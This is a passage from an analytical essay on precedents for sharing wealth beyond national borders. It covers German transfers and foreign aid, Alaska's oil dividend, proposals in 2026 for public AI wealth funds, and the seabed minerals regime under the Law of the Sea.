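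Part of the explanation is that nobody had caused the shock. Many Germans had blamed the Greek crisis on other people's dishonesty, but they could hardly blame Italians for a virus. This may have made Germans more sympathetic. It also made the fund more like ordinary insurance, which works badly if the insured can cause the damage. Sympathy and insurance reasoning would have led to the same agreement, so we cannot tell from the agreement alone which it was.

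German exporters also had a lot to lose. More than half of Germany's exports go to other EU countries, and factories in Bavaria could not build cars without parts from northern Italy. Merkel argued that Germany could do well in the long run only if Europe did. But exporters had depended on Europe in 2010 too, so their interests alone do not explain why she changed her mind. The threatened economies were larger this time. Greece produced about 2% of the euro area's output and Italy about 15%, and a lasting slump in Italy could have broken up the single market.

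A court ruling also played a part. On 5 May 2020 Germany's Constitutional Court criticised the European Central Bank's purchases of government bonds, which had been keeping borrowing costs down in southern Europe. If the central bank could no longer be sure of holding the euro area together, governments would have to do more themselves. Merkel and Macron presented their plan two weeks after the ruling.

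The fund was also easy for German voters to accept. It was temporary, it created no new tax, and most of the repayments would be due after the politicians who approved it had retired. In this respect, it was more like the transfers to eastern Germany than the 1952 levy.

### Poor countries and the 0.7% target

In 1970 the United Nations General Assembly set a target for rich countries to give 0.7% of their national income in aid. The target has no means of enforcement, but it is a simple kind of pre-agreed sharing because it applies to all future income, including income from technologies not yet invented.

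Germany took 46 years to reach the target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. German aid fell from about 0.42% in 1990 to 0.26% in 1998, the years when payments to eastern Germany were highest. Other donors also cut aid after the Cold War, so those payments did not necessarily cause the fall, but Germany clearly did not become more generous to eastern Germans and the world's poor at the same time. It first reached 0.7% in 2016, largely because the rules let donors count the cost of housing refugees at home for their first year. Aid peaked at about 0.85% in 2022, when Ukrainian refugees were arriving.

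German aid then fell quickly, from 0.68% of national income in 2024 to 0.56% in 2025, DW reports. The coalition that took office in 2025 had said in its programme that it would reduce this share. The development ministry's budget fell again in 2026, to about €10 billion from €11.2 billion in 2024. A shortage of money does not fully explain the cuts, because in March 2025 parliament had relaxed the constitutional limit on borrowing to spend more on defence and had approved a €500 billion fund for domestic infrastructure.

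Most other donors cut too. The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries that keeps the official count of aid, found that its donors gave $174.3 billion in 2025, down from $215.1 billion the year before. The total fell from 0.34% of their income to 0.26%, the largest annual drop on record. If they had all met the target, they would have given about $470 billion.

The OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) reports that the United States cut its aid by 56.9% and accounted for three-quarters of the overall decline. Germany cut its aid by 17.4% but still became the largest donor for the first time, by $135 million. Only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden gave more than 0.7% of gross national income. The OECD expects aid to fall by a further 5.8% in 2026.

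Even these figures overstate what reaches the poorest people. Donors spent about 13% of the total on refugees inside their own countries. Ukraine received $44.9 billion from the donors and the EU's institutions, much of it as loans, while all the least developed countries together received $28.1 billion. Ukraine is at war and poor by European standards, but its donors also have a security interest in helping it that they don't have in helping Malawi.

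Some countries have consistently given more foreign aid than others. Noël and Thérien (1995), in *From domestic to international justice*, found that countries with higher social spending gave more. The kind of welfare state mattered even more than its size. Aid was higher where benefits had what they call socialist attributes, roughly meaning that benefits were universal and fairly equal. They conclude that the principles a country builds into its institutions at home shape how it treats people abroad.

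This finding counts against the fear that generosity at home leaves less for foreigners. It also fits the argument that institutions create solidarity. The Scandinavian countries, which have some of the most universal welfare states, still exceed the target thirty years later. But a comparison of fewer than twenty rich countries cannot rule out that something else, such as high trust or strong left-wing parties, produced both the welfare states and the aid. The theory also explains little about changes over time. Germany's welfare state was much the same in 1998, 2022 and 2025, but the country gave 0.26%, 0.85% and 0.56% in aid in those years.

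In the negotiations over the recovery fund, Denmark and Sweden, two of the most generous donors to poor countries, joined Austria and the Netherlands in opposing large grants to southern Europe. Danes and Swedes presumably feel at least as close to Italians as to Malawians. They may have thought that Italians needed the money less, or that Italy should have managed its finances better.

### What set the amounts

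The table below compares the payments. They are not all of the same kind, since a guarantee costs nothing unless someone defaults.

| Recipients | Payment | Share of Germany's national income |
|---|---|---|
| Expellees and war victims | Levy on property, 1950–51 | About 1.5% |
| East Germans | Net public transfers, 1995 | About 4% |
| Euro-area countries in crisis | Loan guarantees of up to €211 billion | About 8% of one year's income at risk, with little direct loss so far |
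| EU countries after the pandemic | Net cost of grants, until 2058 | About 2% of one year's income in total, or 0.05% a year |
| Poor countries | Official aid, 2025 | 0.56% |

Germany also pays more into the ordinary EU budget than it gets back, by roughly 0.3% to 0.5% of national income in recent years. With the cost of the recovery fund included, Germans give other Europeans about as much as they give poor countries.

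The amounts fall steeply at the national border and then hardly at all, whereas they should fall at each step if solidarity simply faded with distance. A defender of the solidarity reading could answer that need makes up for distance, as in the coin-toss example. That is reasonable, but the amount then depends on need as well as fellow-feeling, and the German figures cannot show how much is due to each.

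Shared institutions explain the steep fall in payments at the border better than national feeling does. The strongest evidence is that payments to East Germans jumped once they joined the same state, and that expellees who had settled in East Germany were treated differently from those in the West. In both cases, membership of the state changed the treatment of people who shared a nationality. National feeling still had a large influence earlier, because it determined who could become a member. West Germany offered citizenship to people from Leipzig and to ethnic Germans from Romania, but not to Poles or Czechs, who were equally near and in many cases poorer.

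Expected return explains the euro-area payments well. Germany acted when a collapse would have hurt its own economy, and in 2010 it lent money that it could have given. But expected return does not explain the pensions of retired East Germans, who were unlikely to move west or to produce anything for export. It also explains little of the aid to the poorest countries, beyond what is meant to buy influence and goodwill.

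The power to enforce mattered less for what Germany agreed to than for how long it kept paying. Taxpayers challenged the solidarity surcharge in Germany's highest court, lost, and kept paying. A farmer in Malawi cannot sue Germany for missing the 0.7% aid target. Putting the target into national law might help, but Britain did so in 2015 and still cut its aid to 0.5% in 2021, because the law only required the government to explain a missed target to parliament.

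The aid target is the closest of these precedents for sharing AI wealth across borders. Governments accepted it when the cost lay in the future and the formula was simple, but most never paid the full amount. A similar promise about AI profits would need either a court that could enforce it or recipients with some other leverage over the payers.

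## Alaska's dividend and the AI wealth funds proposed in 2026

Alaska pays its residents an oil dividend because the oil already belongs to them, whereas foreign aid depends on how generous donor countries choose to be. Owners can claim their share whether or not anyone cares about them. So if the public owns part of what makes AI valuable, AI companies might owe people money even where there is no solidarity.

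### How Alaska came to share its oil money

Oil companies discovered huge reserves on state-owned land at Prudhoe Bay in the late 1960s. A sale of drilling leases soon brought in $900 million, about seven times the state's annual budget. The legislature spent it quickly, and many voters felt it had wasted the money. In 1976, while workers were still building the pipeline that would bring in far more, Alaskans approved a constitutional amendment to save some of the income. The vote was 75,588 to 38,518, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *A Legacy of Stewardship for Generations*. The amendment requires the state to put at least 25% of its royalties and some other mineral income into a Permanent Fund, whose principal it can invest but not spend.

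The vote was a form of sharing by prior agreement, but voters had agreed only to save. The dividend was the idea of Jay Hammond, the state's Republican governor, who described his long campaign for it in a memoir included in Todd Moss's *The Governor's Solution* (2012).

Hammond had tried the idea in the 1960s as manager of a poor fishing district, where 97% of the earnings from the local catch went to people who lived elsewhere. He proposed a 3% tax on the catch and an investment fund that would pay dividends to every resident. Residents voted the plan down twice, even though outsiders would have paid nearly all the tax. Hammond thought they had heard only the word "tax". Later, as governor, he gave Alaskans a $150 tax credit funded by higher taxes on natural gas, and found that almost nobody remembered it. He decided that people would defend a benefit only if they noticed it, so he wanted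 to send everyone a cheque.

Hammond relied on Alaskans' self-interest rather than their kindness. He wrote that he wanted to "pit collective greed against selective greed". Well-connected groups had been getting subsidies at everyone else's expense, and a "militant ring of dividend recipients" would have a selfish reason to stop them. Most legislators opposed the plan, but they passed it in 1980 after Hammond threatened to call them back for a special session and cut their favourite projects from the budget.

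The history of another state savings account suggests that Hammond was right about the politics. The Constitutional Budget Reserve received several billion dollars from legal settlements with oil companies, but it paid no dividends. Legislators borrowed from it year after year, and by the time he wrote, shortly before his death in 2005, they had repaid nothing. Meanwhile, they left the Permanent Fund's spare earnings alone, although they could have spent them by an ordinary vote. In 1999, when the state asked voters whether it could use some of those earnings to balance the budget, 83% voted no.

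### Who counted as an Alaskan

Under the 1980 law, each adult would receive $50 for every year of residence since Alaska became a state in 1959. In the first year, someone who had lived there since statehood would get $1,050, and someone with one year of residence would get $50. Ron and Penny Zobel, who had moved to Alaska in 1978, sued.

The state gave three reasons for paying residents more the longer they had lived in Alaska. The larger payments would encourage people to stay. They would also encourage careful management of the money, because residents who expected to split it equally with a much larger future population would want to take as much as possible now. And they would reward people for what they had contributed to the state over the years.

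In *Zobel v. Williams* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected all three justifications by eight votes to one. It reasoned that extra money for the years before 1980 could not influence decisions people had already made. It also held that rewarding past contributions was not a legitimate purpose, since a state that could pay people by length of residence might also set their taxes or university fees that way. The Court added that such a reward would be ironic in Alaska, quoting a state legislator who had pointed out that the state could not have built the pipeline without newcomers.

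The legislature had a replacement ready, and the first cheques went out on the day of the ruling. Everyone who had lived in Alaska for six months received $1,000. Legislators tried again in 1989, raising the waiting period to two years, but a court struck that down and the wait became one year. According to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Historical Timeline*, the Alaska Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that immigrants who intend to stay in Alaska also qualify.

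So the ownership argument did not by itself give newcomers an equal share. The 1980 law said that the resources belonged to the people "as Alaskans", but gave a recent arrival about a twentieth of what it gave a long-time resident. Newcomers got an equal share because the same federal constitution covered both groups and a court could enforce it.

### What happened to the formula

From 1983 to 2015 the state calculated the dividend with a formula. It took 21% of the fund's net income over the previous five years, slightly more than one average year's income, and divided half of that equally among eligible residents.

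When oil prices fell sharply in 2014 and 2015, Alaska had few other sources of revenue because it had abolished its income tax in 1980. Hammond regretted not vetoing the repeal. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the money for dividends from $1.36 billion to $696 million. Three current and former legislators sued, including Clem Tillion, who had helped Hammond get the dividend through the state senate. They lost in *Wielechowski v. State* (2017), in which the Alaska Supreme Court explained that the state constitution forbids earmarking revenue for a particular purpose. The 1976 amendment made an exception for money going into the fund, but not for money coming out. The dividend therefore has to compete for money with schools and roads in each year's budget.

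| Year | Paid to each resident | What decided the amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,072 | The formula |
| 2016 | $1,022 | The governor's veto |
| 2017 | $1,100 | The legislature |
| 2022 | $3,284 | The legislature, with $662 for energy costs |
| 2023 | $1,312 | The legislature |
| 2024 | $1,702 | The legislature, with an energy rebate |
| 2025 | $1,000 | The legislature |
| 2026 | $1,200 | The legislature, with $200 for energy costs |

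The Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) notes that recent dividends have been larger in election years, a pattern that continued in 2026. Sabbatini (2026) reports in *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1* that the 2025 dividend of $1,000 was the lowest ever after inflation. The fund was worth $83 billion in 2025, but it now pays for more than half of the state's operations.

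Cutting the dividend takes the same amount from everyone. If each person loses $1,000, a family of four loses $4,000, which is 10% of its income if it earns $40,000 and 1% if it earns $400,000. An income tax would have cost poor families much less, but legislators have not brought one back. Still, Alaska has paid a dividend every year since 1982, and Commonwealth North's *Permanent fund has been permanent for 50 years* (2026) puts the total at about $32 billion. Hammond's ring of recipients has kept the state from abolishing the dividend, though not from reducing it.

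### How the dividend changed attitudes

In a 2017 telephone survey of 1,004 Alaska voters, 84% agreed that residents, as owners of the fund, are entitled to equal shares of its earnings. In a 1984 survey, two years after the first cheques, 78% agreed (Harstad, 2017, *Executive Summary of Findings from a Survey of Alaska Voters*), so most people already accepted the ownership argument then.

Attachment to the money grew much more. In 1984, 48% called the dividend an important source of income for people in their community, and in 2017, 79% did. The share who would rather pay more income tax than lose the dividend rose from 29% to 64%, according to the Omidyar Network, which helped fund the Economic Security Project, the group that commissioned the survey and campaigns for cash payments. A survey by AARP, which represents older Americans, found that its Alaskan members favoured a cap on the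 dividend by a 15-point margin. Survey results therefore seem to depend on who asks and what the alternative is.

Harstad also found that 93% supported paying dividends to children, 74% to millionaires, and 71% to people who had lived in Alaska for only a year and a half. The original law would have paid these newcomers almost nothing. Thirty-five years of equal payments may have made equality seem normal, much as Habermas would expect when people live under common laws. But nobody seems to have asked the question in 1980, and voters may already have been more generous than their legislators.

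None of these answers shows that Alaskans came to care more about one another. When Harstad tested reasons for protecting the dividend, 74% found helping struggling families highly persuasive, compared with 60% for helping the poor and needy. He suggests the first reason did better because almost any family could suffer a setback. If so, some people support the dividend as a form of insurance.

Norway's oil fund, set up in 1990, holds more than $2 trillion, or over $390,000 for each citizen. The government uses part of the return to help pay for public services instead of sending citizens cheques. Norwegians therefore benefit according to what they need from the state, whereas Alaskans receive equal amounts. Norway's approach requires more solidarity from taxpayers, since healthy people must accept that the sick will get more out of the fund.

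### The proposals for AI

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June 2026. A sovereign wealth fund is a pool of investments that a government owns. The bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of large AI companies, payable in shares. Fortune (2026) reports that it would apply to companies with annual AI sales above $200 million. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares and could block decisions it thought harmful.

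Bernie Sanders's Senate office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that his proposed fund would be worth $7 trillion. A 5% annual payout would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each person in the United States. Congress has not passed the bill.

President Trump took up a similar idea that month. He told reporters on 5 June that a government stake in AI companies would be like "a partnership with the American public". Reuters' *Trump says he thinks AI companies will agree to 'giving back'* (2026) reported that on 10 June he predicted company executives would agree to give something back. The Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (2026) reported that some of those companies had not heard about the idea. When TIME asked him in October whether he would take a stake, he said he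 might.

The Trump administration has found it easier to acquire shares than to promise anyone the proceeds. Trump wanted a sovereign wealth fund in 2025, but it would have needed Congress's approval, so officials began making deals with individual companies. By late 2026, the Cato Institute's *President Trump’s Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* had counted 41 companies with such deals, including the chipmaker Intel, although 22 of the deals had only been announced. Owning these shares does not oblige the government to pay citizens a dividend.

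OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund in an industrial policy paper in April 2026. It later proposed that it and other large AI companies each give the government 5% of their shares. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, its contribution would be $50 billion, a one-time gift of about $150 per American. It is unclear how firm the offer was. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (2026), by the blogger Cameron, cites a newspaper report that Sam Altman privately denied there was such a plan. Anthropic stayed out of the scheme, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). In October, Anthropic announced its own fund.

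In Britain the Labour MP Liam Byrne has proposed a National AI Dividend Fund. Under the plan in *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026), the fund would take a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets help a company to make a profit. For example, a data centre might owe the public something for a fast connection to the electricity grid. Byrne worries most that British people will turn against AI, as many Americans have turned against data centres. He quotes a King's College London poll in which 65% expected the benefits to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and 7% expected everyone to share them fairly. Byrne proposed the fund as a backbencher, and it was not government policy.

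### Support and distrust

In a Verasight poll of 1,690 American adults, 69% supported Sanders's idea of transferring half of the largest AI companies' stock to a public fund. Support was still 64% when the question mentioned Sanders (Tilo, 2026, *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*).

The same respondents were wary of AI companies. Forty-three percent thought companies design the regulations they propose to benefit themselves. Large majorities wanted companies to publish their safety tests and the government to be able to block risky systems. This suggests that support for the fund goes with distrust rather than trust, but the figures do not prove it because they do not show whether the people who distrusted the companies most were also the keenest on taking their shares. Respondents did not have much confidence in the government either. Only 30% trusted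 it more than the leading developers to judge whether a model was safe.

If distrust explains the support, the poll is weak evidence about solidarity. A person can want to take money and power away from Altman and Musk without caring who gets them. Respondents would also have received over $1,000 a year themselves, at no apparent cost. Some would have paid, though, because many Americans own shares in companies such as Microsoft and Google through their pensions. A better test would be to ask whether people would still support the fund if half the money went abroad.

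### Who owns the knowledge of humanity

Sanders argues that AI companies built their systems from other people's books, research, art and code, mostly without asking or paying them. In a New York Times essay that Financial Express quotes, he concluded that "the wealth it generates must benefit humanity", but his fund would pay people in the United States.

Sanders's plan would pay $1,000 a year to an American who had never written anything, but nothing to a British novelist whose books helped to train a chatbot. Yelizarova's global dividend is also based on the idea of shared knowledge, but it would pay everyone in the world. If Sanders's $350 billion a year were divided among the whole world, each person would get about $42. A family of four in Malawi would gain roughly $170 a year, while an American family of four would get almost $4,000 less than under his plan.

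Sanders could defend the national limit by pointing out that Congress answers to Americans, that other countries can tax what AI companies earn there, and that American taxpayers paid for much of the research behind AI. These points are reasonable, but the last one replaces the claim about humanity with a narrower one about what Americans contributed. Byrne makes a narrow claim from the start. If Britain supplies the land, electricity and public data, it makes sense for British people to receive the return, and a farmer in Malawi has no share in it.

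Contribution is also a weak basis for equal payments. People who wrote more contributed more, and most text on the internet is in the languages of rich countries. To justify paying everyone the same, supporters need a further principle, such as that humanity inherited its knowledge in common and nobody alive has a special claim to it. That principle fits a worldwide dividend better than a national one.

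Alaska's history shows how people come to count as owners. The oil at Prudhoe Bay belonged to Alaskans rather than to all Americans because Congress let the new state choose large areas of federal land. In 1971 Congress settled Alaska Natives' much older claim for 44 million acres and about $900 million, roughly what the state had earned from one sale of leases. Hammond thought the settlement finally passed because the pipeline had to cross land that Native people might own. Native people had bargaining power and the newcomers of 1978 could go to federal court, so neither group had to wait for other Alaskans to feel solidarity with them.

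The ownership argument therefore reduces the need for solidarity, but mostly among people whose ownership is already settled. An Alaskan gets her dividend whether or not her neighbours like her. But somebody first has to decide who the owners are, and where law and bargaining power do not settle this, the decision probably depends on whom the people in charge regard as one of their own. No court could extend an American dividend to people in poor countries the way the Supreme Court extended Alaska's to the Zobels. A Texan can also become an Alaskan by moving to Alaska, but most Malawians who would like to become Americans do not have that option.

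A national dividend might even make it harder to share AI wealth with foreigners. Once Americans were receiving $1,000 a year, they would have to accept smaller cheques for foreigners to be included. Hammond expected self-interest to make recipients defend the money against politicians, and it would also lead them to defend it against outsiders.

### How far AI resembles oil

Alaska owned the land under Prudhoe Bay before any company drilled there, so it could charge for the oil as a landlord. AI companies already have shareholders, and Sanders's proposed tax would take half of the stock from them. The shareholders would certainly challenge it in court. Public ownership of AI is therefore an argument for passing such a law, whereas Alaska legally owned its land from the beginning.

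Unlike oil fields, companies can also move. A firm that expected the tax might shift its headquarters abroad before it took effect, or develop its next model in a foreign subsidiary. Leaving would not be easy, since data centres and their power supplies are expensive to replace and the United States restricts exports of the best chips. American law also treats some companies that move abroad as if they had stayed. A one-time tax gives firms little reason to leave afterwards, unless they expect a second one. Any company that needs a data centre in Britain would find it hard to avoid Byrne's charge for grid connections, but one that doesn't could build in France.

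The value of the fund is another problem. Cameron points out that technology companies pay out very little of their profits in cash, and that a 5% dividend would be about ten times the usual rate. At the usual 0.5%, a $7 trillion fund would pay each American around $100 a year. To pay each person $1,000 a year, the commission would have to sell about 5% of its shares annually. Its stake in each company would fall from half to about 30% after ten years, so it would gradually give up the control that Sanders wants it to have. Cameron also expects the shares to lose much of their value if the government seizes half of them in order to slow the companies down.

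Sanders's office replies that if AI companies lose value, the companies, not the government, will bear the losses. This is true only in that the government would not have paid for the shares. The fund would own half of every company, so its value would fall with theirs. Alaska and Norway protect themselves from this kind of risk by investing their oil money in many industries around the world.

A fund that owns only AI companies would, however, be worth most if AI became very profitable, which is also when workers would be most likely to need the money. But it would replace only a small part of their wages. American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to Prospect, and $350 billion is about 3% of that.

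Ownership also gives a government a reason to protect the companies it is supposed to regulate. Prospect notes that Norway still issues licences to drill in the Arctic despite its environmental record at home, and suggests that Altman sees 5% of OpenAI as a cheap way to discourage strict rules. Sanders hopes that a public commission would instead use its votes to slow AI down when necessary. If it did, the companies would probably earn less and everyone's payment would shrink. Voters who relied on the money might then resist safety rules as firmly as Alaskans have resisted losing their dividend.

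## Seabed minerals: a sharing rule agreed before the wealth existed

Alaskans could claim a share of their oil because Congress had let the state take the land above it. Nobody owned the deep ocean floor, so governments first had to decide whose it was. In 1970 they declared that its minerals belonged to all of humanity. No company had yet mined there commercially, and estimates of the minerals' value were little better than guesses. That declaration is the closest precedent, among agreements between states, for a promise to share AI wealth.

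The minerals that attracted most interest were polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps that lie on the seabed several kilometres down and contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese.

### Malta's proposal

On 1 November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, asked governments to consider putting the seabed beyond national limits under international control. An American congressman had already objected that there was no reason to hurry, since new legal barriers would deter investment before anyone could mine there. According to the official record of the speech, the United Nations' *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967), Pardo answered that technology was advancing quickly and that the countries that had it would soon take the seabed for themselves. He wanted governments to consider the question "before events take an irreversible course".

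Pardo took his figures from a book by John Mero, who estimated that the nickel in the Pacific's nodules would last 150,000 years at the 1960 rate of consumption, compared with 100 years for known reserves on land. Mero thought mining and processing a ton of nodules would cost about $28.50 and yield metal worth $40 to $100. Later that day, Pardo suggested that by 1975 an international agency could have $5 billion a year to spend on poor countries, not far short of all official aid at the time. His estimate assumed the agency's territory would begin close to shore, where there was oil.

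In December 1970 the General Assembly declared the deep seabed and its resources the "common heritage of mankind", by 108 votes to none with 14 abstentions. No state could claim any part of it, and mining had to benefit everyone, with particular attention to the needs of poor countries. The declaration left the details to a future treaty.

### Why rich countries agreed

Poor countries had most of the votes in the General Assembly, but votes alone could not make anyone pay. In 1969 a majority called for a halt to seabed mining until an international system existed to govern it. The United States voted against the resolution and did not consider itself bound by it.

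Poor countries also had something the great powers wanted. Many coastal states were extending their territorial waters from 3 nautical miles to 12. The Strait of Gibraltar is less than 8 nautical miles wide at its narrowest, so a warship could pass down the middle on the high seas under the old limit, but would be in Spanish or Moroccan waters under the new one. The American and Soviet navies wanted a guaranteed right of passage through such straits. This allowed poor countries to negotiate passage and the sharing of seabed minerals as a single bargain, much as some later linked sharing flu viruses to getting access to vaccines.

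Uncertainty made it easier for rich countries to promise to share seabed wealth. In May 1970 President Nixon proposed a treaty that would treat the seabed beyond a depth of 200 metres as common heritage and collect substantial royalties, largely to help poor countries. Everyone knew that only a few rich countries had the technology to mine the deep ocean and that Malta had no prospect of doing so, which meant this was not mutual insurance of the kind that two evenly matched rivals might agree on. Governments were uncertain mainly about how much the minerals would earn and when, so rich countries were giving up something that might never be worth anything.

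Governments already knew that offshore oil was valuable and whose coasts it lay near, and they did not agree to share it. Pardo reported that American offshore production had grown from about 25 million barrels in 1947 to 240 million in 1965. The treaty gave each coastal state the resources within 200 nautical miles of its shore. These zones cover more than a third of the sea and hold most of the known offshore oil and gas. Poor coastal countries pushed for this as hard as rich ones, although it gave landlocked Malawi nothing. Governments therefore shared only the wealth they could not yet value. The comparison with seabed minerals is imperfect, because coastal states had claimed the oil near their shores well before 1967.

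### What the 1982 treaty promised

Negotiators began work on the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1973 and finished it in 1982. Article 140 requires that mining in the international seabed benefit humanity as a whole, regardless of where countries are located, and that the International Seabed Authority share the proceeds fairly.

The convention also set up the Enterprise, a mining company that the Authority would run on behalf of all its members. A firm that wanted to mine had to propose an area large enough for two mines and divide it into two parts of equal estimated value. The Authority would then reserve one part for the Enterprise or for developing countries. The firm had an incentive to divide the area fairly because it did not know which part it would get.

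The negotiators also had to decide how much to charge. *Financial Terms of Contracts* (1978), a memorandum by the chairman of one negotiating group, considered whether the Enterprise should pay the same charges as private firms. Delegates disagreed about how profitable a mine would be. James Sebenius, who worked for the American delegation, described in *Negotiating the Law of the Sea* (1984) how a computer model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology helped them compromise. The model estimated what a typical mine would earn. Better information therefore made this part of the agreement easier, although the model did not predict which country would own a mine.

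Article 82 covers the parts of continental shelves that lie more than 200 nautical miles from shore. The convention lets a country keep the oil and minerals in that part of its shelf if it shares a little of their value. The Norwegian Offshore Directorate's *United Nations convention on the law of the sea Article 82* gives the rates. The country pays nothing for a site's first five years of production and 1% of the value of production in the sixth. The rate then rises by one percentage point a year until it reaches 7% in the twelfth year. For a site producing $1 billion of oil a year, the country would owe $10 million in the sixth year and $70 million a year from the twelfth. The Authority would pass the money on, giving particular weight to the poorest and landlocked countries. Developing countries that are net importers of a mineral do not have to pay for producing it. No country has yet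 made a payment under Article 82.

### How rich countries renegotiated the terms

By the late 1970s seabed mining looked technically possible. In 1978 a consortium led by the Canadian nickel company Inco lifted about 800 tonnes of nodules from the Pacific. In 1980 the United States passed a law that let its companies mine the international seabed while the negotiations continued. Several other industrial countries passed similar laws, so firms from all these countries no longer needed a treaty to start mining.

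The United States voted against the convention in 1982, along with Israel, Turkey and Venezuela, while 130 countries voted for it. President Reagan objected to the limits on production, compulsory technology transfer and how little say the United States would have in the Authority's decisions. In 1983 he announced that the United States would still follow the convention's rules on navigation, and he claimed a 200-mile economic zone for the country. The linked bargain depended on rich countries having to accept the seabed terms to get the rest of the convention, but Reagan got most of what the United States wanted without accepting them.

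This change had causes besides better information about mining. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, had offered to help finance the Enterprise in 1976, when mining companies were already exploring the seabed. Reagan was far more hostile to international economic planning, and metal prices were falling when he rejected the treaty. The alternative that American law provided probably mattered more than any new estimate of profits.

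By late 1993 enough countries had ratified the convention for it to take effect, but almost all were developing countries, and Iceland was the only western European country among them. They risked having to run the Authority without the countries most able to pay for it or to mine. In July 1994 they accepted an agreement that rewrote the seabed rules.

| | 1982 convention | 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
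| Technology | Miners had to sell it to the Enterprise on fair terms if it was not on the open market | The Enterprise and developing countries buy it on the open market or form joint ventures |
| Production | A ceiling tied to growth in demand for nickel | No ceiling |
| Payments by miners | Fixed rates, such as 5% of the metal's value for ten years and 12% after that | Rates to follow later, in line with those for mines on land |
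| The Enterprise's first mine | Member countries had to fund it | No duty to fund it |
| Developing countries that lose metal exports | A system of compensation | Help from whatever the Authority has left after its costs |

The 1994 agreement kept the principle of sharing but removed most of the provisions that would have cost rich countries something. Some of the changes were probably improvements. For example, the dropped production ceiling would have protected mining countries by keeping metal prices high for everyone else, including other poor countries. Germany, Japan, Britain and most other industrial countries then joined. They had a selfish reason, because a company that plans to spend billions on a mine wants an exclusive right to the site that other countries will respect. President Clinton signed the agreement, but the Senate has never voted on whether to join the convention.

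### The payment rules in 2026

The Authority has approved 32 exploration contracts since 2001 but has not finished its rules for commercial mining. In 2019 it discussed a royalty, modelled by economists at MIT, that would start at 2% of the metal's value and rise to 6% after five years. African governments considered such rates too low. The table applies several royalty schedules to a site that produces $1 billion of metal a year for 25 years, including the schedule for new American leases off American Samoa. *American Samoa, Wetstone, and the Beginning of a Brand New Industry* (Van Dyke, 2026) reports that royalty as 2% for five years and 5% after that.

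| Schedule | Total over 25 years | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 convention, production charge | $2.3 billion | The Authority, for humanity |
| 2019 model | $1.3 billion | The Authority, for humanity |
| Article 82 | $1.19 billion | Countries in the convention, through the Authority |
| American Samoa leases | $1.1 billion | The United States |

At 6%, the mine would bring the Authority $60 million a year. The Authority's budget is about $15 million a year, which would leave $45 million, or about half a cent for each person in the world.

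Even that may be too optimistic, because seabed metal would compete with metal from mines on land, many of them in developing countries. At the Authority's meetings in July 2026, the conservation group Oceans North cited an economic study's estimate that producers on land would lose $1.9 billion in a peak year, far more than the Authority would earn. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), South Africa, Indonesia, the Philippines and the Democratic Republic of the Congo could each lose hundreds of millions of dollars a year in tax. If these estimates are right, poor countries as a group could be worse off with seabed mining even if every miner paid in full.

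Governments have not settled who would receive the money either. They could divide it directly between countries or put it into a common heritage fund that countries would apply to. The Pew Charitable Trusts warned the meeting that applying for money could feel very different from being entitled to it. Malawi and Uganda asked for a system that also reached countries with no link to a mining company. Countries that sponsor mining companies have an advantage. The Pacific states of Nauru (now called Naoero) and Tonga, for instance, sponsor subsidiaries of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that explores areas once reserved for developing countries.

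### Licences under American law

In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining, including in international waters. Within days The Metals Company applied through an American subsidiary under the 1980 law. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which issues the permits, began letting companies apply for exploration and commercial mining together. The next day the company applied again and raised the area it wanted to mine from 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres. Parts of that area are also covered by contracts that its other subsidiaries hold with the Authority.

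Other companies followed. Alberts and Alegría calculated in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* that in the main nodule field, between Hawaii and Mexico, companies had sought or received American rights to an area about half the size of the area the Authority had already allotted. American claims also overlap about 80,000 square kilometres that the Authority has reserved for the Enterprise.

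Fifty-six years after Nixon proposed royalties for the world's poor, a NOAA spokeswoman told Alberts and Alegría that the industry wanted to recover the minerals "for the benefit of the United States". The United States argues that the convention's seabed rules bind only the countries that joined it, and that everyone else may mine under the traditional freedom of the high seas. The Authority and many of its members reply that unilateral mining would break international law.

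The Authority has little power over the United States and only a little more over The Metals Company. In July 2025 it began an inquiry into whether its contractors were meeting their obligations. The company's Nauru and Tonga subsidiaries took the Authority to the international tribunal that hears seabed disputes. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026), the tribunal ordered the Authority in July 2026 to give the subsidiaries the information they needed to answer its questions. In the same month the Authority extended the Nauru subsidiary's contract. The Authority's members may have more influence through their own laws, because The Metals Company relies on a ship from Allseas, which is based in Switzerland, a member of the Authority.

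The Metals Company said on 9 November 2026 that it expected NOAA's decision on its seabed mining permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Van Dyke's *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months* reports that a NOAA official had recently given a slower timetable, promising the first commercial permit within twelve months. Conservation groups have sued NOAA over an earlier step in the process. Commercial deep-seabed mining has not yet begun anywhere.

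### Was the scheme unwanted or just unprofitable?

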